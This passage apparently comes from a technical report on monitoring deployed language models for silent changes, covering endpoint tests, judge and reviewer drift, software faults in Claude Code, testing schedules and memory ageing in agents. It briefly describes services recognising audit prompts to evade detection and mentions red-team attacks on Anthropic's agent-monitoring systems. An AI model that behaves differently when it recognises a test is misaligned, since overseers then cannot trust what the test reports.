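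A relay might also send only some of its requests to the cheaper model. Miao and colleagues estimate that share by finding the mixture of two models' stored answers that best fits the relay's answers. In simulations of an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests. The estimate covers only the audited requests, and a relay that detects these requests could send them to the right model.

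### What the cheap tests miss

The tests above flag changes that may not matter to anyone. In December 2025, after Stability Monitor flagged the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. One change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged affected only how tokens were turned into text, not their probabilities. When Miao and colleagues changed a relay's settings but kept the right model, the relay often failed their audit. An instruction to answer in a particular format was enough to make DeepSeek's model fail at least 99% of the time.

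An alarm also doesn't show which behaviour has changed, or whether it got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance in their test explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Accuracy can stay the same even when the distance is large, and a model's response to a single letter is almost no guide to its sycophancy or its skill at repairing software.

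Missing a real change is the more dangerous error. A test that sends requests straight to the endpoint does not cover the product around the model, so it would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which lay in that product's settings and software. A test of the first token can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, a provider could make answers shorter at busy times without affecting how they begin. Dima and colleagues can detect some of these later changes by comparing features of longer texts, such as sentiment and range of vocabulary, but their method needs far more output.

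Faults that affect only some requests are hard to catch too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* mentions faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A fault affecting one request in six would have to shift the log probabilities of those requests by about 6 to trigger the alarm used in the field study.

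Finally, a provider could recognise the test prompts and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because being caught would harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. But passing a test does not prove that the service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, makes this point about model equality testing, which covers only the samples it examines.

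### A two-level schedule

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test as a trigger for more thorough checks. Combined with a slower fixed schedule for the changes it can't see, this gives a simple routine:

1. Send the cheap test every hour. Compare the results with those of the previous day and with a fixed baseline.
2. After an alarm, repeat the cheap test immediately. A hundred more one-token requests cost less than a cent at GPT-4.1 prices.
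3. If the shift is still there, run the full evaluation and store a new baseline for the cheap test.
4. Run the full evaluation every few weeks even if there has been no alarm.

The alarm also makes the full evaluation more informative, because it gives the date of the change. The monitor can pool all the results since the previous alarm and compare them with the new ones in a single test, avoiding the repeated comparisons that cause false alarms. Suppose the monitor has six earlier evaluations of 700 new tasks each. Comparing a new evaluation with only the latest one gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 7.3 points. Comparing it with all six gives the same chance of detecting a drop of 5.6 points. Pooling assumes that the cheap test missed no changes between the two alarms.

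The saving depends on how many harmful changes the cheap test catches. The table below uses the earlier example, in which one 8-point drop a year costs $5,000 a week until somebody finds it, and a full evaluation costs $300 and always reveals it. It assumes three alarms a year, most harmless, and two days from a change to its confirmation. For the rows with an alarm, the fixed interval comes from applying the square-root rule for sudden drops to the share of drops the alarm misses. Figures are annual and rounded to the nearest $100.

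| Schedule | Full evaluations | Losses before detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation every day | $109,500 | $400 | $109,900 |
| Full evaluation every week | $15,600 | $2,500 | $18,100 |
| Full evaluation every 2.5 weeks | $6,200 | $6,200 | $12,500 |
| Alarm catches 50% of drops, fixed evaluation every 3.5 weeks | $5,300 | $5,100 | $10,400 |
| Alarm catches 80%, fixed evaluation every 5.6 weeks | $3,700 | $3,900 | $7,600 |
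| Alarm catches 95%, fixed evaluation every 11 weeks | $2,300 | $2,800 | $5,000 |

The cheap test adds only about $2 a year, so there is little reason to run it less often than hourly. Most of the remaining cost comes from the drops it misses. Nobody appears to have measured what share of harmful changes these tests catch. The share probably varies with how people use the model, and may be high for a developer who sends requests directly to an endpoint but much lower for someone who relies on a product such as Claude Code. Without better evidence, it is safer to assume 50% than 95%, and the fixed evaluations should be no more than a month apart.

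The two-level schedule is worthwhile only if full evaluations are expensive. DailyBench, a public volunteer project, tested five models four times a day on a light version of a standard benchmark for $5 a day, or 25 cents per evaluation. It stopped after 40 days because of the cost, but a business with thousands of dollars at stake could run the evaluation every day at that price, if the benchmark is sensitive enough.

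Too many alarms can also cancel the saving. If the cheap test catches 80% of harmful drops, the schedule costs less than evaluating every 2.5 weeks only if there are fewer than about 19 alarms a year. Most, but not all, endpoints in the field studies were far below that rate. In November 2025, Stability Monitor found a change at nearly every check of one model on DeepInfra's endpoint, but none on the endpoint run by the model's maker, Moonshot. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, whoever is monitoring has to raise the threshold so that ordinary variation doesn't trigger an alarm, or go back to evaluating only on a fixed schedule.

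## Working out what changed after an alarm

An alarm means that scores have changed more than expected from noise alone. The cause could be a worse model, a stricter judge (a language model that scores another model's answers), a change in the human reviewers, harder questions from users, or a change to the software around the model. Mistaking the cause can lead a team to waste effort rolling back a model that hasn't got worse, or to leave a real fault in place because they took it for a scoring problem.

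A monitor can separate these causes by holding the other things constant, in this order:

| Step | What stays the same | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score stored answers again | The answers | If the scores move, the judge or the reviewers have changed |
| 2. Run a fixed set of prompts again | The prompts and the scoring | If these scores hold while live scores fall, suspect the users |
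| 3. Send those prompts through the product and straight to the endpoint | The prompts and the scoring | If only the product's scores fall, suspect the software. If both fall, suspect the model |

The scoring comes first because it is cheap to check and the other steps rely on it. Step 1 is possible only if the monitor has kept the old answers as well as their scores. (Calculations with no named source are again original.)

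### A second alarm for the judge

The judge model is usually also accessed through an endpoint, so its provider can change it without notice. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can then change even when the answers stay the same.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to check for this continuously. A cheap judge scores all of a product's answers, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. An e-process, the running measure of evidence described earlier, tracks whether quality has fallen and triggers the main alarm. If the strong judge becomes harsher, this alarm can go off even though the product is as good as before.

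Before monitoring begins, Li therefore sets aside 200 answers that people have already scored, called anchors. After every fifth new answer, the current strong judge re-scores one anchor, picked at random. A second e-process tracks the gap

judge's score − human score

and sounds the anchor alarm if the gap moves too far from its starting average in either direction. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a worse product cannot move the gap. Apart from chance, only a change in the judge can.

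The verdict depends on which alarms sound and when, with a waiting window of W answers:

- **No change:** neither alarm sounds.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm sounds before the main alarm, without it, or no more than W answers after it.
- **System:** the main alarm sounds and no anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window.

"System" means everything except the judge, so it includes the users. Each e-process has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the window. A longer window delays a "system" verdict, but the chance of wrongly concluding that the judge changed is still at most 10%.

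### Why the anchors have to win a race

When the judge becomes stricter, both e-processes grow at once. If the main alarm sounds more than W answers before the anchor alarm, the rule wrongly attributes the judge's change to the system. In one of Li's runs, the judge became stricter after answer 300. The anchor alarm sounded at answer 735 and the main alarm at 1,098, so the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge.

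If the anchors are re-scored too slowly, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the system. With a large artificial shift in the judge's scores and a window of 50 answers, the full set of 200 anchors raised the alarm after a median of 120 answers, and the change was not attributed to the system in any of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 answers, the anchor alarm took 420 answers, and the change was wrongly attributed to the system in 48 of the 60 runs.

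Strengthening the main monitor makes wrong verdicts more common unless the anchors are also re-scored more often. With a realistic change to the judge and the same re-scoring rate, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 3% with the weakest main monitor to 33% with the strongest.

### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 items with any change starting after item 300. To test a silent judge update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge, which raised most scores slightly. The method detected the update in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to a change in the system.

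Those results slightly overstate how well the method works. The main alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was very unlikely to set it off. A separate comparison in the paper, which seems to exclude alarms that sounded before the change, gives a detection rate of 97% on the chatbot answers, so two of the 60 successes were probably false alarms that happened to give the right verdict.

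The harder test used a stricter judge prompt, with instructions to reserve top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. These instructions lowered most scores and could set off the main alarm. The table shows in how many of 120 runs the system was wrongly identified as the cause.

| Waiting window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 | 5 |
| 150 answers | 18 | 1 |
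| 300 answers | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, the verdict was right in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers. It was right more often on the summaries because the strict prompt lowered their scores further, which set off the anchor alarm sooner.

In half of the 120 runs, however, the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict for those. So 53 of the 110 verdicts counted as correct did not report a real decline in the product. After a "judge" verdict, the monitor should take stored answers from before and after the alarm and score them with one version of the judge. If the later answers still score lower, something besides the judge has changed.

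Li also tried what the paper calls the industry default, a rolling test that compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% significance level after every new reading. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams, because of the repeated testing problem described earlier.

The method is weaker at catching real declines in the product. When only the product got worse, the method was right in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers, missed the decline in 17 and wrongly attributed it to the judge in two. It was right in 56 runs on the summaries.

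The set-up with 200 anchors costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, or roughly $1.00 per 1,000 answers instead of $1.56. The anchors account for 20 of those 64 percentage points. A version with fewer checks costs 21% as much but misses most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of collecting human scores.

A monitor can also avoid most of the race by re-scoring all 200 anchors as soon as the main alarm sounds, which costs about 31 cents at Li's prices. Comparing each new score with the same judge's old score for that anchor removes the noise from disagreements between the judge and people. For helpfulness, the silent update moved scores by 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two judges agreed exactly on 64% of answers. With 200 anchors, that shift would be three to seven standard errors, depending on how far apart the judges' scores were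 on the other 36%.

Regular re-scoring is still useful, because a judge that becomes more lenient can hide a real decline. The main alarm then does not go off, so re-scoring only after an alarm would miss the decline.

### Judges that change without moving the average

Li's method tracks average gaps, which can miss important changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. On a pool of 220 proposals, the newer Gemma model was 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, a difference that could have been chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

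The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of a larger pool of proposals, although it still wrote a specific critique of each one. Its average score also changed, but correcting the average could not restore the lost distinctions between proposals.

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 scoring requests and asks three things in order:

1. Does one score make up more than half of the results, or does the new judge barely separate sound work from flawed work? If so, don't use it.
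2. Does the new judge rank items differently, by more than two runs of the same version would? If so, score the old items again with the new judge, or keep the old one.
3. Has only the average moved? If so, adjust for the shift.

The researchers set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the check needs more testing. It did give sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models.

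Their results also show the limits of a small anchor set. The anchors overstated Gemma's shift, which was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on the wider pool. They understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 on the anchors but 0.73 on the pool. Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but a monitor shouldn't simply subtract their average shift from the live scores.

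### Faults in one part of the traffic

Once the judge has passed its check, it helps to break the scores down by topic, type of user or model version before looking for a cause. Li simulated a decline that affected only the helpfulness of creative-writing answers. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of this decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it in about half of the runs when the judge scored 20% of answers, and in nearly three-quarters when it scored 30%.

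Pooling all types of request dilutes a fault that affects only one of them. If creative writing makes up a sixth of the traffic, a 12-point fall there lowers the overall average by only 2 points. The evidence from each answer grows with the square of the change, so looking only at creative writing gives about six times as much evidence as pooling, even though it uses a sixth of the answers.

Tracking each topic separately requires a higher alarm threshold, just as watching many behaviours does. With five measures of quality and six topics, the e-process has to reach 300 instead of 50, which takes about 46% more evidence. The separate series would still detect this fault roughly four times as fast. They would be slower to detect a small decline that affected every topic equally, so an overall series is worth keeping too.

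Li's anchors are not split by topic, so the anchor alarm would be slow to sound if, for example, a judge became stricter only about code.

### Separating reviewers from the agent

Human reviewers create the same problem as judges. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent Zara, reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. On the batches they shared, B's scores for the overall index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

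The effect on the average was large enough to hide a real improvement. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations. B scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. After adjusting for the reviewers, the rise was 0.48. From March to August, the adjusted index rose by 0.53, while the raw scores showed almost no trend.

Overlapping reviewers make this adjustment possible. Each score is

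agent's level in that batch + reviewer's leniency + noise

When reviewers A and B score the same batch, they are judging the same agent, so the average difference between their scores measures how much more lenient one is than the other. The change in A's scores from one batch to the next measures the change in the agent, because the reviewer is the same. If B had replaced A on 21 May with no overlap, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

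The method assumes that neither reviewer gets harder interviews than the other, and that their leniency stays roughly constant. The second assumption held only approximately. The gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 over nine batches, which is more variation than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose slightly more steeply than the adjusted figures.

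A monitor should estimate the gap between reviewers separately for each measure, because one correction per reviewer is not enough. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than Reviewer A about response time, but flagged critical failures less often. They nearly agreed on whether the video froze.

Overlap cannot reveal a change in standards that all the reviewers share. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the agent would have appeared to improve. Zhang and Esposito also checked support tickets, which don't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This is the same direction of change as in the reviewers' scores, though users may also have become less likely to complain.

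Exam boards test for shared changes more directly by giving current reviewers old answers to score. The US education statistics agency, NCES, does this for its national school assessments. For questions with two or three possible scores, it expects agreement between the old and new scores to be within 8% of the agreement between reviewers in the earlier round.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) warns that the usual analysis can find drift where there is none if staff choose which old answers to re-score by their original scores. Suppose 90% of answers pass, and a second scoring by the same standards turns 5% of all answers from pass to fail and another 5% from fail to pass. If staff re-score 50 old passes and 50 old fails, about three passes will become fails and 25 fails will become passes. The pass rate in this sample rises from 50% to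 72%, so the scorers appear to have become more lenient even though their standards have not changed.

Choosing old recordings at random avoids this. Otherwise, the monitor can compare the new scores with those a second reviewer gave at the time, separately for each original score, as Donoghue and Sgammato recommend.

### Has the model changed, or have its users?

If the scoring has not changed, the next step is to run the fixed prompts again. If their scores are steady while scores on live traffic have fallen, this suggests that users are asking for different things.

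Suppose 80% of requests are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets 50% right. Its overall score is 82%. If hard requests rise to 40% of the traffic, the score falls to 74%, even though the model is as accurate as before on both kinds. To remove this effect, the monitor can recalculate the new score by weighting the current accuracy on easy and hard requests by their old shares. If that score is still 82%, the change in the mix explains the whole fall.

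Seegmiller and Preum (2026) report in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that even moderate shifts in users' prompts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. The effect on any one product could be much smaller, so it is better to measure it than to assume this figure applies.

Working out what changed after an alarm requires a record of what kind of request each score came from. In Zhang and Esposito's study, software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. The recordings didn't include information about the job or the applicant, so the researchers could not adjust for either change.

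Steady scores on the fixed prompts don't prove that the users changed. In a blog post about three bugs at Anthropic, Willison (2025) quotes the company as admitting that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If live scores fall even among requests of the same kind, the fixed prompts may be missing the fault. Adding some recent failed requests, with the users' permission, is then more useful than running the old prompts again.

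### Finding a fault in the software

To tell whether the product or the model changed, the monitor can send the same prompts through the product and straight to the model's endpoint. The settings have to match, or a difference in temperature or system prompt will look like a software fault.

Anthropic reports that the three Claude Code changes described earlier left its endpoint unaffected. They reached different users at different times:

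| Change | Active in 2026 | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that removed earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of those models and Opus 4.7 |

The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and together the three looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Separate charts for each model, reasoning setting and type of session would have been easier to interpret. For example, a user who chose high effort and never left a session idle should have seen no decline before 16 April.

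Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing the bug because of two unrelated changes, one of which hid it in most sessions. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running evaluations to see what each line did. An outside monitor can make a similar comparison by keeping an old version of the product and running it beside the new one, as long as the provider still supports the old one.

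If the scores fall on both routes, the remaining possible causes are the model and the systems the provider runs it on. The endpoint tests described earlier can narrow down when the change happened, but an outsider usually needs the provider's help to tell which one changed.

### Checking the change log against dates when nothing happened

The change log should include updates to the product, prompts, settings, judge, reviewers and fixed tasks. It should record when each update reached users, because somebody may have written the code days earlier.

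A match between an alarm and an entry in the log can easily be a coincidence. Zhang and Esposito counted 27 groups of code changes in just over five months. At that rate, there is about a 70% chance of finding at least one within three days of a random date. The chance of finding one of the three production releases that close is only about 12%, so a match with a release is much better evidence.

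The log is more convincing if the scores that moved are the ones the logged changes should have affected. The share of Zara's interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and engineers had worked on that part of the agent. Scores for interruptions, speech pacing, coherence and freezes showed no trend, and no logged change addressed them. But three of those four scores were already nearly perfect, so they had little room to improve.

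A further check is to look at dates when nothing should have happened, which researchers call placebo dates. Zara's model supplier launched a new version on 23 April, but the agent kept using the old one under its fixed name. If the scores had jumped on that date anyway, the method would have been picking up something other than changes to the agent. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each event with the two before:

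| Date | Event | Change in the index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | New release of the agent | +0.20 |
| 23 April | Supplier's launch, not used by the agent | +0.02 |
| 16 July | New release | 0.00 |
| 29 July | New release | +0.12 |

The index passes the test, but critical failures do not clearly do so, because they rose almost as much around the placebo date (4.0 percentage points) as around the April release (4.7 points). The two comparisons share two batches, so the release may have caused both rises. The supplier also launched new versions on 7 and 9 July, but those dates were too close to the 16 July release to use.

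One placebo date is a weak test, so it is better to repeat the comparison at every date without a logged change and see how often the scores move as much as they did after a release. Zara's unexplained rise of 0.34 in late May was larger than the change around any of the three releases. Something outside the log could therefore have caused the April rise too, so the release is only the most likely explanation.

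## How current monitoring practice compares

Published advice on how often to check a deployed AI system ranges from once a week to once a year. None of the guidance described below derives its interval from how noisy the test is, how fast the system changes and what a late discovery costs. (Calculations with no named source are again original.)

### Reading 100 records every few weeks

The most specific advice is for teams building products on language models. The AI Evals FAQ's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system* (2025) recommends reading at least 100 new traces (full records of how the system handled a request) in each review, typically every two to four weeks. Between reviews, the team reads 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly unusual ones such as very long conversations. New products need a full review every week until the kinds of failure stop changing, while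 a mature product might need one only every month.

A hundred traces are enough to discover the common failures. If a failure affects 3% of requests, 100 random traces have a 95% chance of including an example, compared with 37% for 15 traces. But 100 are too few to measure most changes. If the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% between two reviews, the difference will be statistically significant only about half the time. The team can't estimate the failure rate from the weekly traces, because it picks ones that look suspicious. A team that reads traces therefore still needs a repeated test on fixed tasks.

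The recommended interval reflects what teams already do, but the square-root rule for sudden drops shows when that interval would make sense. Suppose a review costs $500 in staff time and always reveals any fault, and one lasting fault appears each year. The best interval is then two weeks if an undiscovered fault costs $13,000 a week, and four weeks if it costs $3,250 a week.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest that researchers who use models to label text over a long study run periodic drift checks, such as quarterly ones. They also advise re-running a fixed set of texts with known answers whenever the provider, model version or settings change. At the average rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues found across commercial endpoints, the chance of at least one change in a quarter is 19%. A researcher who discovers a change at a quarterly check doesn't know which of the last three months'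 labels came from the altered model. A weekly check would narrow that period to seven days, and would cost little if the set contained a few hundred short texts.

### What AI companies commit to

One company, Anthropic, has given a reason for its testing interval (Anthropic, 2026). Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, originally required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and judged that the extra time had made the tests better at revealing what its models could do. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

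The longer interval makes sense if the extra time improves the tests enough. By the earlier formula for tests that can miss a change, quarterly tests with 50% power take 4.5 months on average to detect one. Six-monthly tests with 80% power take just as long and need half as many rounds a year. But if power rises only to 60%, the average delay grows to seven months. Anthropic did not quantify the improvement.

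Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months since February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reports cover all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each report uses evidence about capabilities, threats and safeguards to assess overall risk at the time of publication. The reports are meant to show whether the models are too dangerous, so a model could become noticeably worse at programming without affecting the assessment.

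Outside evaluators have often worked to the AI developer's timetable. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published reviews of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Reviews like these can examine a system in much more depth than a daily benchmark, but they don't show whether a model has changed since the last review.

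### What official rules require

The US standards agency NIST has not recommended an interval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" as an open question. The paper draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants also asked whether dates or events should determine the timing, and one described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events".

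The EU's AI Act doesn't set an interval either. *Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, with monitoring proportionate to the system's risks. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance, including a template for monitoring plans.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign must reassess their safety procedures at least every 12 months and update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. If a deliberate change undermines the case that a model is safe, they must complete a full new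 assessment before releasing the changed model.

The code gives no reason for the six-month interval. By the square-root rule, six months is the best interval if a full assessment costs $1 million, one harmful change a year goes unnoticed, and such a change costs about $150,000 a week. A change that led to deaths or disrupted critical infrastructure could cost far more, so the lighter tests between full assessments matter a great deal.

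The code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, but it doesn't specify how small a change the company must be able to detect. A batch of 50 new tasks would miss a 10-point fall about 70% of the time, so "no significant change" on a small test is a poor reason to skip an update.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These are counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If the company relies on a monthly check, a breach could be five weeks old before the report is due.

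### Three faults in Claude Code

The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 are a useful test of these schedules because Anthropic published exact dates for each.

On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort on 7 April, after 34 days.

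The bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, starting on 26 March. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. The bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

In the last change, on 16 April, the company instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction after four days.

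Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. A fault that affects only some users can be hard to see in the total number of complaints. Suppose the daily total has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and a fault doubles complaints from a tenth of users. The total rises by only 10%, or half a standard deviation, so the increase takes about two weeks to detect.

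### What each schedule would have caught

The table shows the chance that at least one test date falls during each episode, assuming each test takes less than a day and the schedule starts on a random date.

| Interval between tests | Lower effort (34 days) | Lost reasoning (15 days) | Shorter answers (4 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 2 weeks | 100% | 100% | 29% |
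| 4 weeks | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 3 months | 37% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 months | 19% | 8% | 2% |

If the April drop was 3 percentage points, detecting it takes about 2,100 runs with new tasks. A tracker that does 50 runs a day, as MarginLab's does, would have had only 200 by the time Anthropic withdrew the instruction. That would have given it about a 14% chance of detecting the drop, or 32% if it used the same tasks every day. The real chances would have been lower, because these figures assume its operators knew which four days to examine.

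A fortnightly batch of 700 tasks has more power if it runs during the four-day drop. It would then detect the drop 36% of the time with new tasks and 80% of the time with repeated ones. But there is only a 29% chance that it runs in those four days, so its overall chance of detecting the drop is 10% with new tasks and 23% with repeated ones.

The change in reasoning effort lasted long enough for a daily test to catch it. Anthropic did not publish how much the change affected quality. If the drop in March was about 4 points, roughly what NinjaHawk measured for a later model, a CUSUM with 50 new tasks a day would have taken 19 days on average to detect it. That would have been around 23 March, two weeks before Anthropic restored the old default. The test would have had to use the default effort setting, because always requesting high effort would have hidden the change.

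Testing more often would have exposed the bug only if the tests included idle sessions. No test of the endpoint would have shown any of the three changes.

Recording output length might have worked better than measuring accuracy. If the standard deviation of output length is as large as the average, about 120 runs give an 80% chance of detecting the 26% shortening that NinjaHawk saw at medium effort. Having the same chance of detecting a 4-point drop in accuracy takes 1,200 runs. The April instruction limited length directly, so its effect would probably have shown up quickly too. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but a sudden change in length is a good reason to run a larger evaluation.

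### Testing after known changes

Anthropic knew when it released each change, so it did not need a regular schedule to decide when to test. It tested all three changes before release. It accepted the small loss of quality from lower effort, its tests did not expose the bug in idle sessions, and its evaluations of the shorter answers were too narrow. Repeating those tests every day after release would probably have produced the same results.

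Anthropic's remedies mostly apply before and during a release. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also go through soak periods, running for a while before wider release, and then reach users gradually.

The broader evaluations address the April failure most directly, since several weeks of narrower tests had missed it. A gradual release lets the company compare users who have the change with users who don't on the same day, so busy servers or a shift in the kinds of request affect both groups. Detecting a 3-point drop this way takes about 4,250 sessions in each group, which a popular product can collect quickly. Scoring the sessions is difficult, though, because most users never report whether an answer worked.

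Testing after every known change misses unannounced changes, such as most of those in the interviewing agent Zara. It can also miss harm that arises when changes interact. Anthropic found that its instruction to write less did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that instruction alone might not have revealed the harm.

Regular tests can find changes from any source if the tasks cover the affected behaviour, but they find them late and can miss short faults. It therefore makes sense to combine the two approaches, as the AI Evals FAQ, Camuffo and colleagues and the EU code all do. If tests before release catch three-quarters of harmful changes, the square-root rule doubles the best interval between regular tests, from 2.5 weeks to five in the earlier example with $300 batches. The shorter interval still applies to outside users, because they rarely hear about changes in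 advance.

### Agents whose memory changes

A system normally stays the same between repeated tests unless somebody changes it, but an agent that keeps a memory of past conversations can change through use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring these changes, which can happen even if the underlying model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers simulated users who had 50 conversations, or sessions, with an agent, and in some experiments up to 200. In the main experiments, they asked the agent about facts from earlier sessions, such as a budget or a project decision, at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. They graded the answers against an answer key, without a judge model. The agent could read its memory at a checkpoint but not add to it, so the test did not affect later results.

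They compared ten memory systems and found four ways for an agent to get worse:

- It may lose details when it condenses its notes. One system that kept a summary had lost 88% of the facts by session 50 with the model GPT-4o mini, and 56% with the newer GPT-6 Luna.
- Similar facts may crowd out the right one. A simple search-based system kept every fact, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 points with either model.
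- It may answer with an old value after the user has changed it. The same search-based system did this for 57% of the changed facts with GPT-4o mini and 54% with GPT-6 Luna.
- It may lose facts after somebody replaces the model that maintains its memory. In the worst case, the share of stored facts still in memory at the end was 64 points lower than in a matching run without the replacement. The search-based systems lost nothing.

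A monitor who starts every test in a new session would see level scores while people who had used the agent for months got worse answers. Weeks are the wrong unit for scheduling tests of an agent's memory, because someone who uses the agent every working day reaches session 50 in ten weeks, while someone who uses it once a week takes nearly a year.

The search-based system fell 37 points over 42 sessions, or about 0.9 points a session. If the decline were steady, a system used for five sessions a week would lose more than 4 points a week. Real agents may age more slowly, because the researchers deliberately filled the conversations with competing facts. Steady ageing is easier to predict than a level that wanders at random, so a monitor who has measured the curve once can use it to plan later tests.

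To separate ageing from other changes, a monitor can save copies of the memory after, say, 10, 50 and 200 sessions and test the model with the same questions using each copy. Differences between copies tested on the same day show the effect of a longer history. If the score for one copy changes between two dates, that points to the model or software, because the memory is the same. The monitor also has to create new users' memories with the current system from time to time, since an update may affect how it writes notes.

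Zhu and colleagues trace the cause of a failure further by giving the agent progressively more help. Suppose it answers 50% of questions correctly by itself, 70% when the researchers give it the relevant entries from its own memory, and 90% when they give it the relevant parts of the original conversations. The first gap comes from poor retrieval and the second from failing to store information properly. The agent gets the remaining 10% wrong even with the relevant evidence. A stronger model may help with those errors, but does much less for an agent that retrieves the wrong entries.

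User complaints are a weak safeguard because the wrong answers often look normal. With the search-based system, GPT-4o mini rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, although the researchers note that their prompt discouraged it from declining. Accuracy fell when the researchers asked for a task that depended on a remembered fact, such as an email to "my gym", instead of asking for the fact directly. A regular test should include such tasks, because testing only with direct questions overstates how well the memory works.

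### Models that learn while in use

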